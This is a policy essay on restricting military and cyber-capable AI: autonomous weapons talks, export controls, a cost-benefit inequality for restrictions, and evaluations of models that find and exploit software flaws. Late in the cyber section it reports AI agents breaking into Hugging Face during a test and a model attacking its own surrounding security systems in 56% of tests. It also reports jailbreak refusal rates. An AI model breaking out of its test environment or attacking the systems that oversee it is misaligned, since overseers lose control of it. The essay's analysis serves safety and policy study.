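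No arms manufacturer took part in this operation, and the model was on general sale.

### Purpose-built systems and general-purpose models

The munitions list already covers military drones, the control systems that let drones fly and attack as a swarm, and command systems specially designed to link listed weapons. A foreign army would probably need a licence to get Maven, but it would not normally need one to subscribe to a commercial language model. The brief American order of June 2026 was an exception.

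| Use | What it typically runs on | Existing restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Logistics and paperwork | Business software and general-purpose language models | Secrecy rules for the data; little that is specific to AI |
| Intelligence analysis | Vision models adapted to military images, with a general-purpose language model | Munitions list for some intelligence software |
| Planning and target identification | A military command platform with a general-purpose language model inside | Munitions list for the platform; the supplier's terms for the model; the laws of war |
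| Autonomous weapons | Military drones, or civilian parts with adapted open-source vision models | Munitions list for military drones; national policies; the laws of war |
| Offensive cyber operations | General-purpose models with hacking tools | Commerce list for some intrusion software; developers' safeguards |

Palantir says its platform works with many different models. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks, and the department's research chief, Emil Michael, has promised never again to depend on a single one. Another country's army could put an open-weight model into its own platform, but it would still need the satellites, the intelligence feeds and the engineers to connect them. Michael has described that integration as slow and difficult. Export law can therefore still restrict access to a system like Maven, even if the language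 model inside is easy to replace.

Drones and cyberattacks are harder to limit by restricting access to equipment. DJI, the largest maker of civilian drones, suspended sales to both Russia and Ukraine in April 2022, but both armies kept getting its products through other buyers. A hacking group needs even less equipment, so there is less to restrict.

### The case for restricting autonomous weapons

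A remotely piloted drone needs a pilot, so an army that wants to fly 10,000 at once must find and train thousands of people. With fully autonomous drones, a handful of people could launch the same attack. This would remove a limit on how much violence a small group can carry out and leave fewer soldiers who could refuse an unlawful order.

The UN human rights office has warned that armed groups and criminal organisations could increasingly get autonomous weapons that target people unless states prohibit them. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) adds in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) that police forces might adopt them. It also doubts that these weapons could reliably recognise wounded or surrendering soldiers, whom the laws of war protect.

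The Red Cross proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people and limiting the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and radars. Unlike these, a civilian object may be a lawful target only temporarily. A bus can become one while it carries troops, but it may be carrying schoolchildren again by the time the weapon strikes.

Critics reply that nobody can control the ingredients of these weapons. Ferguson lists 3D printing, drone designs, explosives, graphics chips and open-source AI models, all widely available and easy to hide. He also thinks inspectors could not verify a ban, because states can conceal or falsify software. A drone might require a pilot's approval for each strike during an inspection, then operate without it the next day. The objection is strong against any plan to keep the technology from everyone, as the nuclear powers try to do with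 plutonium, but weaker against a ban on use, since a treaty could still discourage governments from buying these weapons in bulk and passing them to militias.

Autonomous weapons can also help smaller states defend themselves. Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia and faces constant jamming, and Ferguson argues that only AI-enabled defences could stop an attack by 10,000 AI-enabled drones. The Red Cross proposal would still allow much of this defensive use, because incoming missiles and advancing tanks are military by nature, but it would ban autonomous attacks on infantry, which are important to a country under invasion. Even so, Ukraine was among the states that supported or were open to a new protocol, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

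### Do AI drones favour small states or great powers?

Ferguson calls it "flatly wrong" to conclude from the Iran war, as some observers have, that drones favour smaller and less advanced countries. He expects military AI models in large data centres to control huge drone forces, much as a few giant companies came to dominate the internet. He thinks power will depend on drone factories, AI infrastructure, training data from real battles and a government's ability to reorganise its forces.

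Not all of Ferguson's figures support that view. Ukraine expects to make ten million drones in 2026, while the Pentagon planned to raise American production of military drones to 300,000 by 2027. Ferguson also believes that the United States lost the war with Iran and that Russia can no longer advance in Ukraine. He blames both failures on outdated armed forces and poor leadership rather than on any advantage of small states. Even if he is right, neither war shows a great power winning because of its data centres.

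The two sides of this argument are partly talking about different systems. A drone can follow a marked target using a cheap onboard computer, without a data centre. Finding and striking 1,000 targets in a day in a distant country takes satellites, aircraft, bases and a platform like Maven. A small state can use drones to inflict heavy losses on an invader, but it would still be far from able to strike on that scale. It may also depend on a larger country for the drones, since China dominates the industry that supplies them. Withholding frontier models from an army would therefore affect its planning and analysis more than its drones.

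### American policy on human judgement

The 2023 version of Pentagon Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapons but requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every strike. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces use them. Weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected are exempt from this review, as are certain defences that fire automatically at incoming missiles under an operator's supervision.

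"Appropriate" is open to interpretation. For a gun that defends a ship, it might mean switching the system on, while for a drone over a city it might mean approving each attack. The Pentagon can also change or waive its policy. Anthropic's terms of use went further and ruled out fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon rejected this limit in favour of "any lawful use".

### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols already restrict mines and incendiary weapons and ban blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule.

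On 4 September 2026, a group of government experts agreed on a non-binding text that sets out elements of a possible agreement on autonomous weapons, including a definition and a requirement for human judgement and control. Austria complained that a few delegations had removed important paragraphs at the last minute, according to the automatic transcript in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. By August, the draft had already lost a rule that would have limited the weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, and it contained no ban on targeting people. An earlier draft, CCW GGE (2025), came closest to an export control. It would have required states to refrain from making or transferring autonomous weapons with no lawful use, except for a few for training and developing countermeasures.

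The treaty's members held their review conference in Geneva from 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on new rules. About 100 countries wanted those rules to be legally binding, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. Russia had told a preparatory meeting in September that existing law was enough and that each state should decide how to exercise control. The United States wanted more work on how existing law applies.

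News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported that the conference ended on 21 November with a compromise that gives the experts two years to develop an agreement and allows them to recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but noted that the Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, pointing out that 163 states had backed negotiations a month earlier in a General Assembly committee, where no single country has a veto.

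Some observers now want willing states to negotiate elsewhere. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines did this in the 1990s and had a treaty by 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined it, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all of which border Russia, decided to leave.

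## Is AI enough like a weapon to be controlled like one?

A landmine is made to injure people, so a government that bans its sale gives up few other uses. Anyone who wants to restrict frontier models the way states restrict weapons has to explain why the rules should apply to a product that most people use for ordinary work and few would ever use to hurt anyone.

### The argument for the comparison

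In his Noahpinion essay, Smith explains that states keep the most destructive weapons for themselves because a state that a private militia could defeat could no longer make laws or protect anyone. The owner of a single nuclear bomb could not defeat the American armed forces but could destroy a city without them being able to stop it.

Smith believes that AI will soon give private individuals comparable power. He quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who points out that large-scale destruction takes both motive and ability. Somebody with a grudge can carry out a school shooting but probably cannot release a plague, because that takes expertise few people have. A model that supplied the expertise would remove this protection. Smith imagines a heartbroken teenager who bypasses an AI agent's safeguards and has it arrange for a laboratory to make a deadly virus. Nobody has done this, and Smith offers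 it as a forecast. He suspects that governments have not regulated agents as weapons because no one has yet used them that way, just as few people thought of airliners as weapons before September 2001.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) bases a plan on the comparison with weapons. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed Scale AI, which supplies training data. They fear that widely available AI hackers and virologists would "lower barriers for rogue actors to cause catastrophe". They argue that a technology should not spread if it can cause a catastrophe and helps attackers more than defenders. They want governments to treat advanced AI chips much as they treat fissile material, and developers to guard the weights of dangerous models, since a model whose weights are public has "irreversibly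 proliferated". They still want states to use AI to strengthen their economies and armed forces.

Most arms control began after the weapons already existed. In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) argue that restraint should come before a technology takes a military form or becomes too widespread to restrict. They say a company's decision to release a model can directly affect the risk from weapons of mass destruction, so developers should work out limits with governments and weapons experts beforehand. In April 2026, their research centre brought together more than 100 people from these groups in Pacific Grove, California, where biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the risks of genetic engineering. The organisers later published seven non-binding principles, including one that developers share responsibility for anticipating risks.

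Shaw and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that existing arms control could restrict AI. Treaties work best on things that states can define and count, but AI may have its largest effects through the systems it changes. The institutions are weak too. The 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document, and negotiators had already removed all language on AI from the draft.

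They also don't think that a terrorist building a bomb in a cave should dominate the discussion. Fissile material is still hard to get, whoever gives the advice. AI might do more to help a technically advanced state that is stuck on one step of a weapons programme, or it might mislead leaders who rely on it to interpret a warning of attack. A ban on sales to the public would do little about either risk. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon expects that artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking, would leave the nuclear powers as vulnerable to one another as they are now but could put weapons of mass destruction within reach of many more people. The comparison with weapons is therefore most persuasive for private users, who would gain a capability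 that the nuclear powers already have.

Smith's appeal to the state's monopoly on force also applies to the companies that make AI. He quotes the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who argues that if a private company built nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the US military, the government would have every incentive to destroy the company. In *AI's Oppenheimer Moment*, an essay for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, Torenberg (2026) makes much the same point with a hypothetical fast-food company that owns the atomic bomb. This argument supports government control of Anthropic and its competitors, but it gives no reason to stop an ordinary customer, such as an accountant, from using their models. Restrictions on sales have to be justified by what customers could do with the models.

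### Is a general-purpose technology a weapon?

Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, deny that AI is a weapon. They expect most of its uses to be commercial, and many of its military uses to help people make decisions. Nuclear technology has a much narrower range of uses, since it supplies less than 10% of the world's energy and its most important political application is the bomb. They concede that AI might make it easier to build a weapon of mass destruction, but argue that training more physicists would too, and "we don't regulate advanced degrees like we do weapons". Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, also consider treating AI as a class of weapons a category error.

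In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, host Dwarkesh Patel compares AI to industrialisation. A nuclear bomb does one thing, he argues, while industrialisation changed every part of the economy. It also made aerial bombing and chemical weapons possible, and free societies regulated those uses without giving the government control of every factory. Patel would likewise ban specific destructive uses of AI, such as cyberattacks, that would be just as unacceptable if a person carried them out.

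Supporters of restriction can reply that governments already control exports of things used to make weapons, such as uranium and precision machine tools. The comparison with physics degrees is also rather weak, because a physicist takes years to train and may refuse to help a terrorist, while a company can offer the same model to a million strangers at once.

Patel's remedy is also incomplete. Cyberattacks are already illegal in most countries, so a ban on them adds little unless AI makes offenders easier to catch. Punishment deters people who fear prison and suits harms that a society can absorb, but it is much less useful against someone who wants to kill as many people as possible and does not expect to survive. Industrial societies license the purchase of explosives as well as punishing bombers.

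In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) give a better answer to the uranium example. They argue that nuclear controls work because a country can run power stations without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium. The United States has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries that aim to exclude both steps. They find no similar way to separate peaceful from dangerous uses of AI, since a system that helps chemists design drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

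Civilian and military nuclear technology overlap. The centrifuges that enrich uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, and France extracts plutonium, which can also be used in bombs, from spent fuel for use in its civilian reactors. Even so, an inspector can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, whereas no instrument can measure how close a chemistry question put to an AI model is to weapons work.

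### Can a government keep AI from spreading?

A resource is excludable if whoever controls it can keep others from using it. Plutonium is highly excludable. Horowitz and Kahn argue that no input to AI is as excludable, though computing power comes closest. The American company Nvidia dominates the design of the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates their production but depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Yet reports of large-scale smuggling suggest that many advanced Nvidia chips have reached China. Horowitz and Kahn also expect Chinese manufacturers to catch up eventually. Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips a developer needs.

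Access to chips affects who can train a model, but a criminal needs only an account or a copy of somebody else's weights. Klyman and Piliero note that intelligence agencies can fairly easily spot reactors, centrifuges and scientists crossing a border, but a file can cross unnoticed. Private companies also do most of the development. By Klyman and Piliero's count, companies built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments built two.

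Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, worry about what a government would do when its restrictions began to fail. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they argue that stopping the spread of AI capabilities would require restricting open-weight models and then even hosted access to capable ones. They ask whether supporters of restrictions would also limit researchers' movement between countries. Each new digital technology with dangerous uses might call for another round of controls, whereas states had to build the nuclear regime only once.

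Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience, the ability to withstand an attack and recover from it. Examples include paying people to report software flaws and screening orders for synthetic DNA. These measures work whether or not an attacker uses AI. If a technical breakthrough suddenly made powerful models cheap to train, they would still work, but a country that had relied on restriction would be badly exposed.

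A restriction can be useful even if it leaks, since nuclear controls slowed down even countries that eventually got the bomb. Horowitz and Kahn accept that export controls give a country time before its competitors catch up, and Kapoor and Narayanan concede that restricting access to advanced AI may help in the short run. Few supporters of restriction expect to contain a capability permanently. They and these critics disagree about whether the delay is long enough to justify the restriction, and whether governments would use the time. Kapoor and Narayanan suspect that politicians find restriction tempting because a president can order it alone, while resilience requires money from Congress and cooperation between many agencies.

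Horowitz and Kahn's other objection is that the value of AI increases by degrees. Even an old, crude nuclear weapon changes a country's position in the world, but an army with last year's AI model may get most of the benefit of this year's. This is a good reason to doubt that withholding the best model would hold back a rival army much. The objection is less convincing for a single task that either succeeds or fails. A burglar gains nothing from a model that can almost open a safe, but a slightly better model might open it.

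The number of developers also matters. Patel says he would agree with Thompson if only one organisation could build robot armies and superhuman hackers, because that organisation should not be a private company. He expects many competing suppliers, so a government refused by one could go to another. But this competition would also make restriction harder, because a criminal refused by one supplier could try another too.

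### Fighter, bomb and model compared

| Feature | Fighter aircraft | Nuclear weapon | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful users | Air forces of approved governments | Five states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Normally anyone who opens an account |
| Civilian value | Almost none | None for the weapon; some for nuclear power | Very large, and most of its use |
| Chokepoint | Production line, engines and spare parts | Enriched uranium and plutonium | Advanced chips for training; the weights while they stay secret |
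| Ease of copying | Very hard without an aerospace industry | Designs are easy to copy; fissile material is not | Almost free for anyone who has the weights |
| Visibility of possession | High, since aircraft need bases and fly in the open | Tests and large plants are hard to hide; a finished warhead is easier | Large data centres are conspicuous; a copied file is not |
| Do defenders need the same thing? | Partly, though missiles and radar also stop aircraft | Only states that rely on nuclear deterrence | Often, especially in computer security |

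Frontier models differ from both weapons most clearly in who uses them. ChatGPT had 100 million users within months of its release in 2022, while only governments approved by the United States can buy the F-35.

The developer of a hosted model keeps some control after the sale, because it can cut off a customer much as the United States can withhold spare parts for a fighter jet it has sold. The developer gives up this control if it publishes the weights. Whether people can be kept from using a model therefore depends partly on how its developer releases it, whereas plutonium is hard to obtain whatever its owner publishes.

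The most awkward difference between AI and weapons is that defenders may need the same AI tools as attackers. A hospital's engineers may need the same model as the thief who is attacking their network, whereas a city does not protect itself from a nuclear bomb by buying one. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that giving defenders powerful tools often gives them the advantage, because they can search their own systems and fix flaws before an attacker finds them. Google, for instance, added language models to its fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs to see what breaks. If a restriction stopped this work while determined attackers trained their own tools, everyone would be less safe.

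### Five tests and an inequality

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, examined attempts at arms control from ancient prohibitions to modern treaties and proposed general conditions that influence whether they succeed (CNAS, 2022). Hendrycks and colleagues' rule uses two conditions, the severity of the harm and the balance between attack and defence. Their critics' objections suggest three more: how much the capability adds to the tools people already have, whether anybody can be kept from using it, and what lawful users would lose.

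A government can put the five together in a simple inequality. It should restrict a capability if

E × U × S − D > V + C

The left-hand side is the harm the restriction prevents in a year. The right-hand side is the benefit it destroys plus the cost of enforcing it. All the terms except E and U are amounts of money, although a government could measure them in lives instead if it did so for every one of those terms.

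- S is severity, the average loss from one successful attack.
- U is uplift, the number of extra successful attacks each year if anyone could use the capability. The comparison is with what attackers could do using search engines, existing software and older models.
- E is excludability, the share of those extra attacks that the restriction would really prevent, from 0 to 1.
- D stands for the balance between attack and defence. It is the harm that defenders would have prevented with the capability but cannot prevent under the restriction.
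- V is the civilian value lost, meaning everything else that lawful users would have gained from the capability.
- C is the cost of enforcement, including vetting customers, monitoring use and prosecuting offenders.

Some of the drawbacks of enforcement are political and hard to measure. Patel fears that a government could stretch terms such as "catastrophic risk" to punish companies that refuse its orders. Kapoor and Narayanan want a stronger justification when a restriction comes before any demonstrated harm, burdens people who have done nothing wrong, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process.

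An example with invented numbers shows how to weigh the effects of restricting access to a model that can take over water companies' control systems. If the model were generally available, there would be four extra attacks a year, costing an average of $500 million each. The restriction prevents 60% of them, which saves 0.6 × 4 × $500 million, or $1.2 billion. But some water companies can no longer use the model to find their own weaknesses, and they suffer $300 million in losses they would otherwise have avoided. This reduces the harm avoided to $900 million. Lawful users also lose $400 million in other benefits, and enforcement costs $100 million, so the restriction has a net benefit of $400 million a year.

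Now suppose that another developer publishes a model with the same capability, so the restriction prevents only 20% of the extra attacks. It saves $400 million, but defenders lose $300 million and the other costs are $500 million, so the government should drop it. With these numbers, the restriction breaks even when it prevents 40% of the extra attacks. Giving vetted water companies access would reduce the losses to defenders (D). If D fell from $300 million to $50 million, the break-even point would fall to 27.5%.

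The inequality also explains some familiar rules. A privately owned nuclear bomb could do enormous harm and has no civilian value, and the material is scarce enough for a ban to work. In Smith's example of cars, the inequality weighs against a ban, because the losses from banning private driving would far outweigh the harm prevented.

It is much less useful for rare catastrophes. In another invented case, an attack would cost $5 trillion. If general availability adds a one-in-1,000 chance of the attack each year, the expected loss is $5 billion a year. If it adds a one-in-100,000 chance, the expected loss is $50 million a year. With V and C together at $500 million, a restriction that worked perfectly and did not hurt defenders would be worthwhile at the higher probability but not at the lower one. Nobody can estimate such a probability precisely enough to tell which case applies.

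Much of the dispute over treating AI as a weapon is about what a government should do when it cannot measure the uplift. In June 2025, Horowitz and Kahn thought it was still uncertain whether AI's help with weapons of mass destruction was a real or hypothetical danger. People who share their doubts will want evidence before paying for a restriction, while those more worried about an irreversible disaster may want to restrict first. The more worried group may also reasonably pay more to avoid a small chance of losing $5 trillion than to avoid a steady loss of $5 billion a year. The inequality treats these two losses as equal, so it cannot resolve the disagreement.

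### Restricting one capability of a model that has many

The inequality would almost certainly fail for AI as a whole, because V would include all the translations, spreadsheets and ordinary software that people make with AI. It may hold for a single capability, since V then includes only the lawful uses of that capability. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether "AI" should be restricted like a weapon.

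The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) proposes a rule based on the same idea. A company or regulator names a "tripwire capability" and commits to extra protection for any model that has it. In the paper's example, the capability is advising a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Developers whose models cannot do this avoid the expense of the extra protection.

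AI capabilities are hard to restrict separately because they come bundled in one model. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* gives the example of phishing, in which a criminal sends an employee a fraudulent message to steal a password. The criminal might use AI to read social media profiles, choose a target and write a convincing email. Each task is also part of ordinary marketing. The harm comes from how the criminal combines them, and a model that receives only the request for an email lacks the information to distinguish phishing from marketing. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that controls inside the model will either block useful work or fail to stop a determined attacker. They would rely mainly on defences outside the model, such as email filters and browsers that warn about fraudulent websites.

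Shaw and colleagues want more restraint before release, but they largely agree about the source of the danger. They think the danger depends far less on the model than on who uses it, what information it can access and what decisions people let it influence.

Phishing is a favourable example for the critics, however, because almost everybody writes emails. Far fewer people have an innocent reason to ask for help in making a dangerous virus spread more easily, so a filter that blocked such requests would inconvenience far fewer people. A developer can also obtain information that the model lacks. For example, the developer can check once that a customer is a hospital and switch on a capability for that customer. Narayanan and Kapoor object to a different arrangement, in which the model would infer a user's intentions from extensive personal information, because it would create new privacy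 and security risks.

The result of the inequality depends partly on how well a developer can separate capabilities. In the invented example of the water companies, lawful users lost $400 million. If the filter also blocked ordinary debugging for programmers in other industries, lawful users' losses might rise to $2 billion, and the restriction would no longer be worthwhile. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot choose who uses it. Unless the developer kept the dangerous skill out of the model during training, it must publish the whole model or none of it, and V becomes the value of having the whole model open.

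The journalist Derek Thompson, whose essay prompted Kapoor and Narayanan's reply, thinks AI differs from earlier technologies because dangerous abilities can emerge without its developers knowing. He believes this may justify extraordinary government powers to stop a sale. If he is right, nobody can apply the five tests until someone has evaluated the model, and the government may want to withhold the whole model until then. This would burden lawful users much less than a permanent restriction, since they would lose only a few weeks of access. Kapoor and Narayanan consider voluntary evaluations before release a fairly mild intervention and think that, if done well, they could give defenders more time to prepare.

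## Should AI that finds and exploits software flaws be restricted?

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each sold a model to the public while withholding its strongest hacking abilities. Attackers can use the same model as the people who repair software, so a restriction like this reduces harm only if it slows the attackers more.

### From a flaw to an attack

A flaw is a mistake in a program that lets someone make it behave in ways its makers did not intend. Before attackers can use a flaw to get into a network, they must turn it into an exploit, a working method of gaining some control over a computer. Many flaws never become exploits because they only crash the program or appear in conditions that an outsider cannot create. The first computer that attackers reach rarely holds what they want. Attackers who start from a hospital receptionist's laptop, for example, still have to work out what else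 is on the network, obtain passwords or permissions, and move from machine to machine until they reach the patient records.

A maintainer, the person or company that looks after a piece of software, searches for flaws much as an attacker does, but then writes a fix, or patch. Exploits for that flaw stop working on every computer that installs the patch, so one repair can undo months of an attacker's work. Maintainers also build exploits themselves, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is serious, which helps when they have hundreds of reports to sort through.

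Defenders have less use for the later stages of an attack. A company may hire testers to break into its own network, but a volunteer who maintains a free image viewer has no reason to move through anyone's network. An AI developer could therefore let a model look for flaws in a customer's code but refuse to help with a whole attack. It is harder to write a rule for exploits, because attackers and maintainers both want them.

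### Simulated attacks on undefended networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. To take it over, a model has to complete 32 steps in sequence, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps. It averaged 22 steps across ten attempts, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

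A month later, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports the results, along with results for Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system.

| Simulated attack | Model | Reported | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
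| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |

Each version had only ten attempts, so chance may explain part of the difference between three successes and six. But the newer version also finished an attack that the older one could not, and both had the same name. A government that tested a model once and then approved it by name could miss an improvement like this.

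In all of these attacks, no security staff tried to stop the model, the networks lacked common defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI also gave it access to the network at the start. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. The results are more informative about small firms with no security team, where an intruder might face little more resistance than the model did. They may even understate the danger to such firms, because the models were still improving when they reached AISI's limit on how much text they could process. AISI is building harder tests with active monitoring and defences.

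AISI also measures how quickly models improve on separate hacking tasks. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then calculates the task length that a model can complete 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, this was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, but by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. The length grows almost threefold in a year at the slower rate and almost sixfold at the faster one.

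Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, but AISI does not know whether they are the start of a faster one. Only six of AISI's tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the tests are too easy to measure the limits of its abilities.

### Flaws in real software

Anthropic says that Mythos Preview could find and exploit vulnerabilities in "almost every piece of software we pointed it at". Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that this included several major cryptographic libraries, shared code that other programs use to encrypt data. The claim comes from the company that makes the model, and it does not show how many of the flaws would have been useful to a criminal, since some are hard to reach in practice.

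A case from October 2026 is firmer evidence that AI can find important flaws. Researchers at the security firm Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol to find two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of the web. Another firm, Wiz, found them separately. PHP's maintainers released emergency patches on 21 October. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Restricts AI Research Into Breaking Encryption* reports that attempts to exploit the flaws surged and some organisations took their websites offline. Since two firms found the same flaws independently, a criminal group with similar tools might have found them too.

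### What OpenAI means by "Critical"

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out when the company must add safeguards to a model. A model reaches the Critical level of cyber capability if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and build working exploits of every severity for them. A model also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

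On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out this level for Astra, a model it was still developing. By 1 September, OpenAI had decided that Astra met the definition, for reasons it gave in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. In case the model had seen the answers during training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws.

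OpenAI's experts also had Astra attack a well-protected browser and operating system. In the browser, the model combined previously unknown flaws so that opening a single file let it run commands on the computer. In the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's rights to full control.

This is better evidence about hard targets than AISI's simulations, but OpenAI was judging its own model. Its published examples also mainly involve finding and exploiting unknown flaws. A browser has strong built-in protections but no security team that can notice an intruder and disconnect a machine, so the examples are weaker evidence about whether Astra could carry out a whole attack against a monitored network.

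OpenAI released Astra on 3 September despite its Critical label. The company limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and planned to include other defenders later through its trusted-access programme. It trained the public version to refuse harmful requests. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers and account monitoring add protection, but a determined attacker can keep trying.

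Limiting who may buy a model does not prevent attacks that the model starts itself. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during one of OpenAI's own tests, with no customer involved. OpenAI later gave its models very difficult hacking tasks in a simulation where they could attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures does not prove that the model is reliable elsewhere.

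### The argument for defenders first

A flaw does the most damage between the day attackers learn of it and the day the owners of vulnerable computers install a patch. Maintainers can start repairs earlier if they get a model before the public does. Anthropic used this reasoning when it gave Mythos Preview to makers of critical software.

Suppose a flawed program runs on 10,000 servers. The maintainer needs 30 days to write a patch, after which owners update 100 servers a day until 1,000 remain that nobody will ever update. If everyone gets the model on the same day and attackers find the flaw immediately, they can attack all 10,000 servers for 30 days before a patch exists. If the maintainer gets the model 90 days before attackers do, the patch is ready on day 30 and owners have updated 6,000 servers by day 90, which leaves attackers 4,000 targets.

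The numbers are invented, and in one respect they make the policy look better than it should. Attackers may learn of the flaw on day 30 without using the model, by comparing the old code with the patched code. All 10,000 servers would still be vulnerable that day, but their owners could install the patch immediately. Under simultaneous release, they would have had to wait a month for it or switch the servers off. A head start is therefore most useful when maintainers can prepare patches quietly and owners install them fast. In October, an AI scan found a flaw that could crash Bitcoin Core, the main software behind Bitcoin, and its developers released patches before disclosing the flaw, according to Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate*.

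#### Systems that nobody repairs

In the example, 1,000 servers never get the patch, however long the head start. Real systems that go unpatched include machines whose manufacturer has gone out of business and equipment that a factory cannot afford to stop. Prins Ralston, head of the Australian Computer Society, says criminals will "go after the server nobody patched or the supplier nobody checked" (Information Age's *Did Anthropic's AI really just break data encryption?*). A restriction protects such systems only while it lasts, so their owners need to replace them or disconnect them from the internet before it ends.

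Maintainers can also fall behind on repairs. Anthropic says models now find so many bugs that people struggle to check, rank and fix them all. A volunteer who receives 500 new reports may take longer to reach the most serious one. Early access to a model helps maintainers more if it comes with money or staff for repairs.

#### Defenders left off the list

A hospital can benefit from Mythos Preview without having access to it. If the company that makes the hospital's software uses the model to find a flaw and sends out a patch, the hospital only has to install it. Limiting access to a short list of approved users is therefore less harmful than it looks, provided the list includes the people who maintain widely used code.

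The hospital would need a capable model to check software it wrote itself or to investigate an attack in progress. Hugging Face was in this position when closed models refused to help it. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI has warned that Astra's safeguards may also stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security. A small organisation is less likely to be an approved user or to have specialists who can manage without the model.

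#### Attackers who already have the tools

If attackers already have a comparable model, restricting the best one mostly holds back defenders. In May, GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones as often as Mythos Preview had in April, which suggests that one company's lead may last only weeks. The Chinese group that attacked about thirty targets in 2025 used a commercially available model, and as open-weight models improve, they will give attackers more choice.

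A state intelligence service can hire specialists and build its own tools, so it would gain less from Mythos Preview than a criminal who had never written an exploit. Withholding the model could prevent many of the criminal's attacks but would do little to stop the intelligence service's. That is a good reason to give early access to the organisations that intelligence services attack, such as power and telephone companies.

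### When AI attacks the mathematics

The flaws Mythos Preview found in cryptographic libraries were programmers' mistakes, and a software update can repair them. A weakness in the underlying mathematics is much harder to fix, because every organisation that uses the method has to replace it. US federal agencies, for example, are switching to methods that should withstand quantum computers, which could break much of today's encryption if somebody built a large enough one. The agencies have until the end of 2030 to change how their most important systems agree on encryption keys and until 2035 to finish the rest, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. A 90-day head start would be far too short for a change on this scale.

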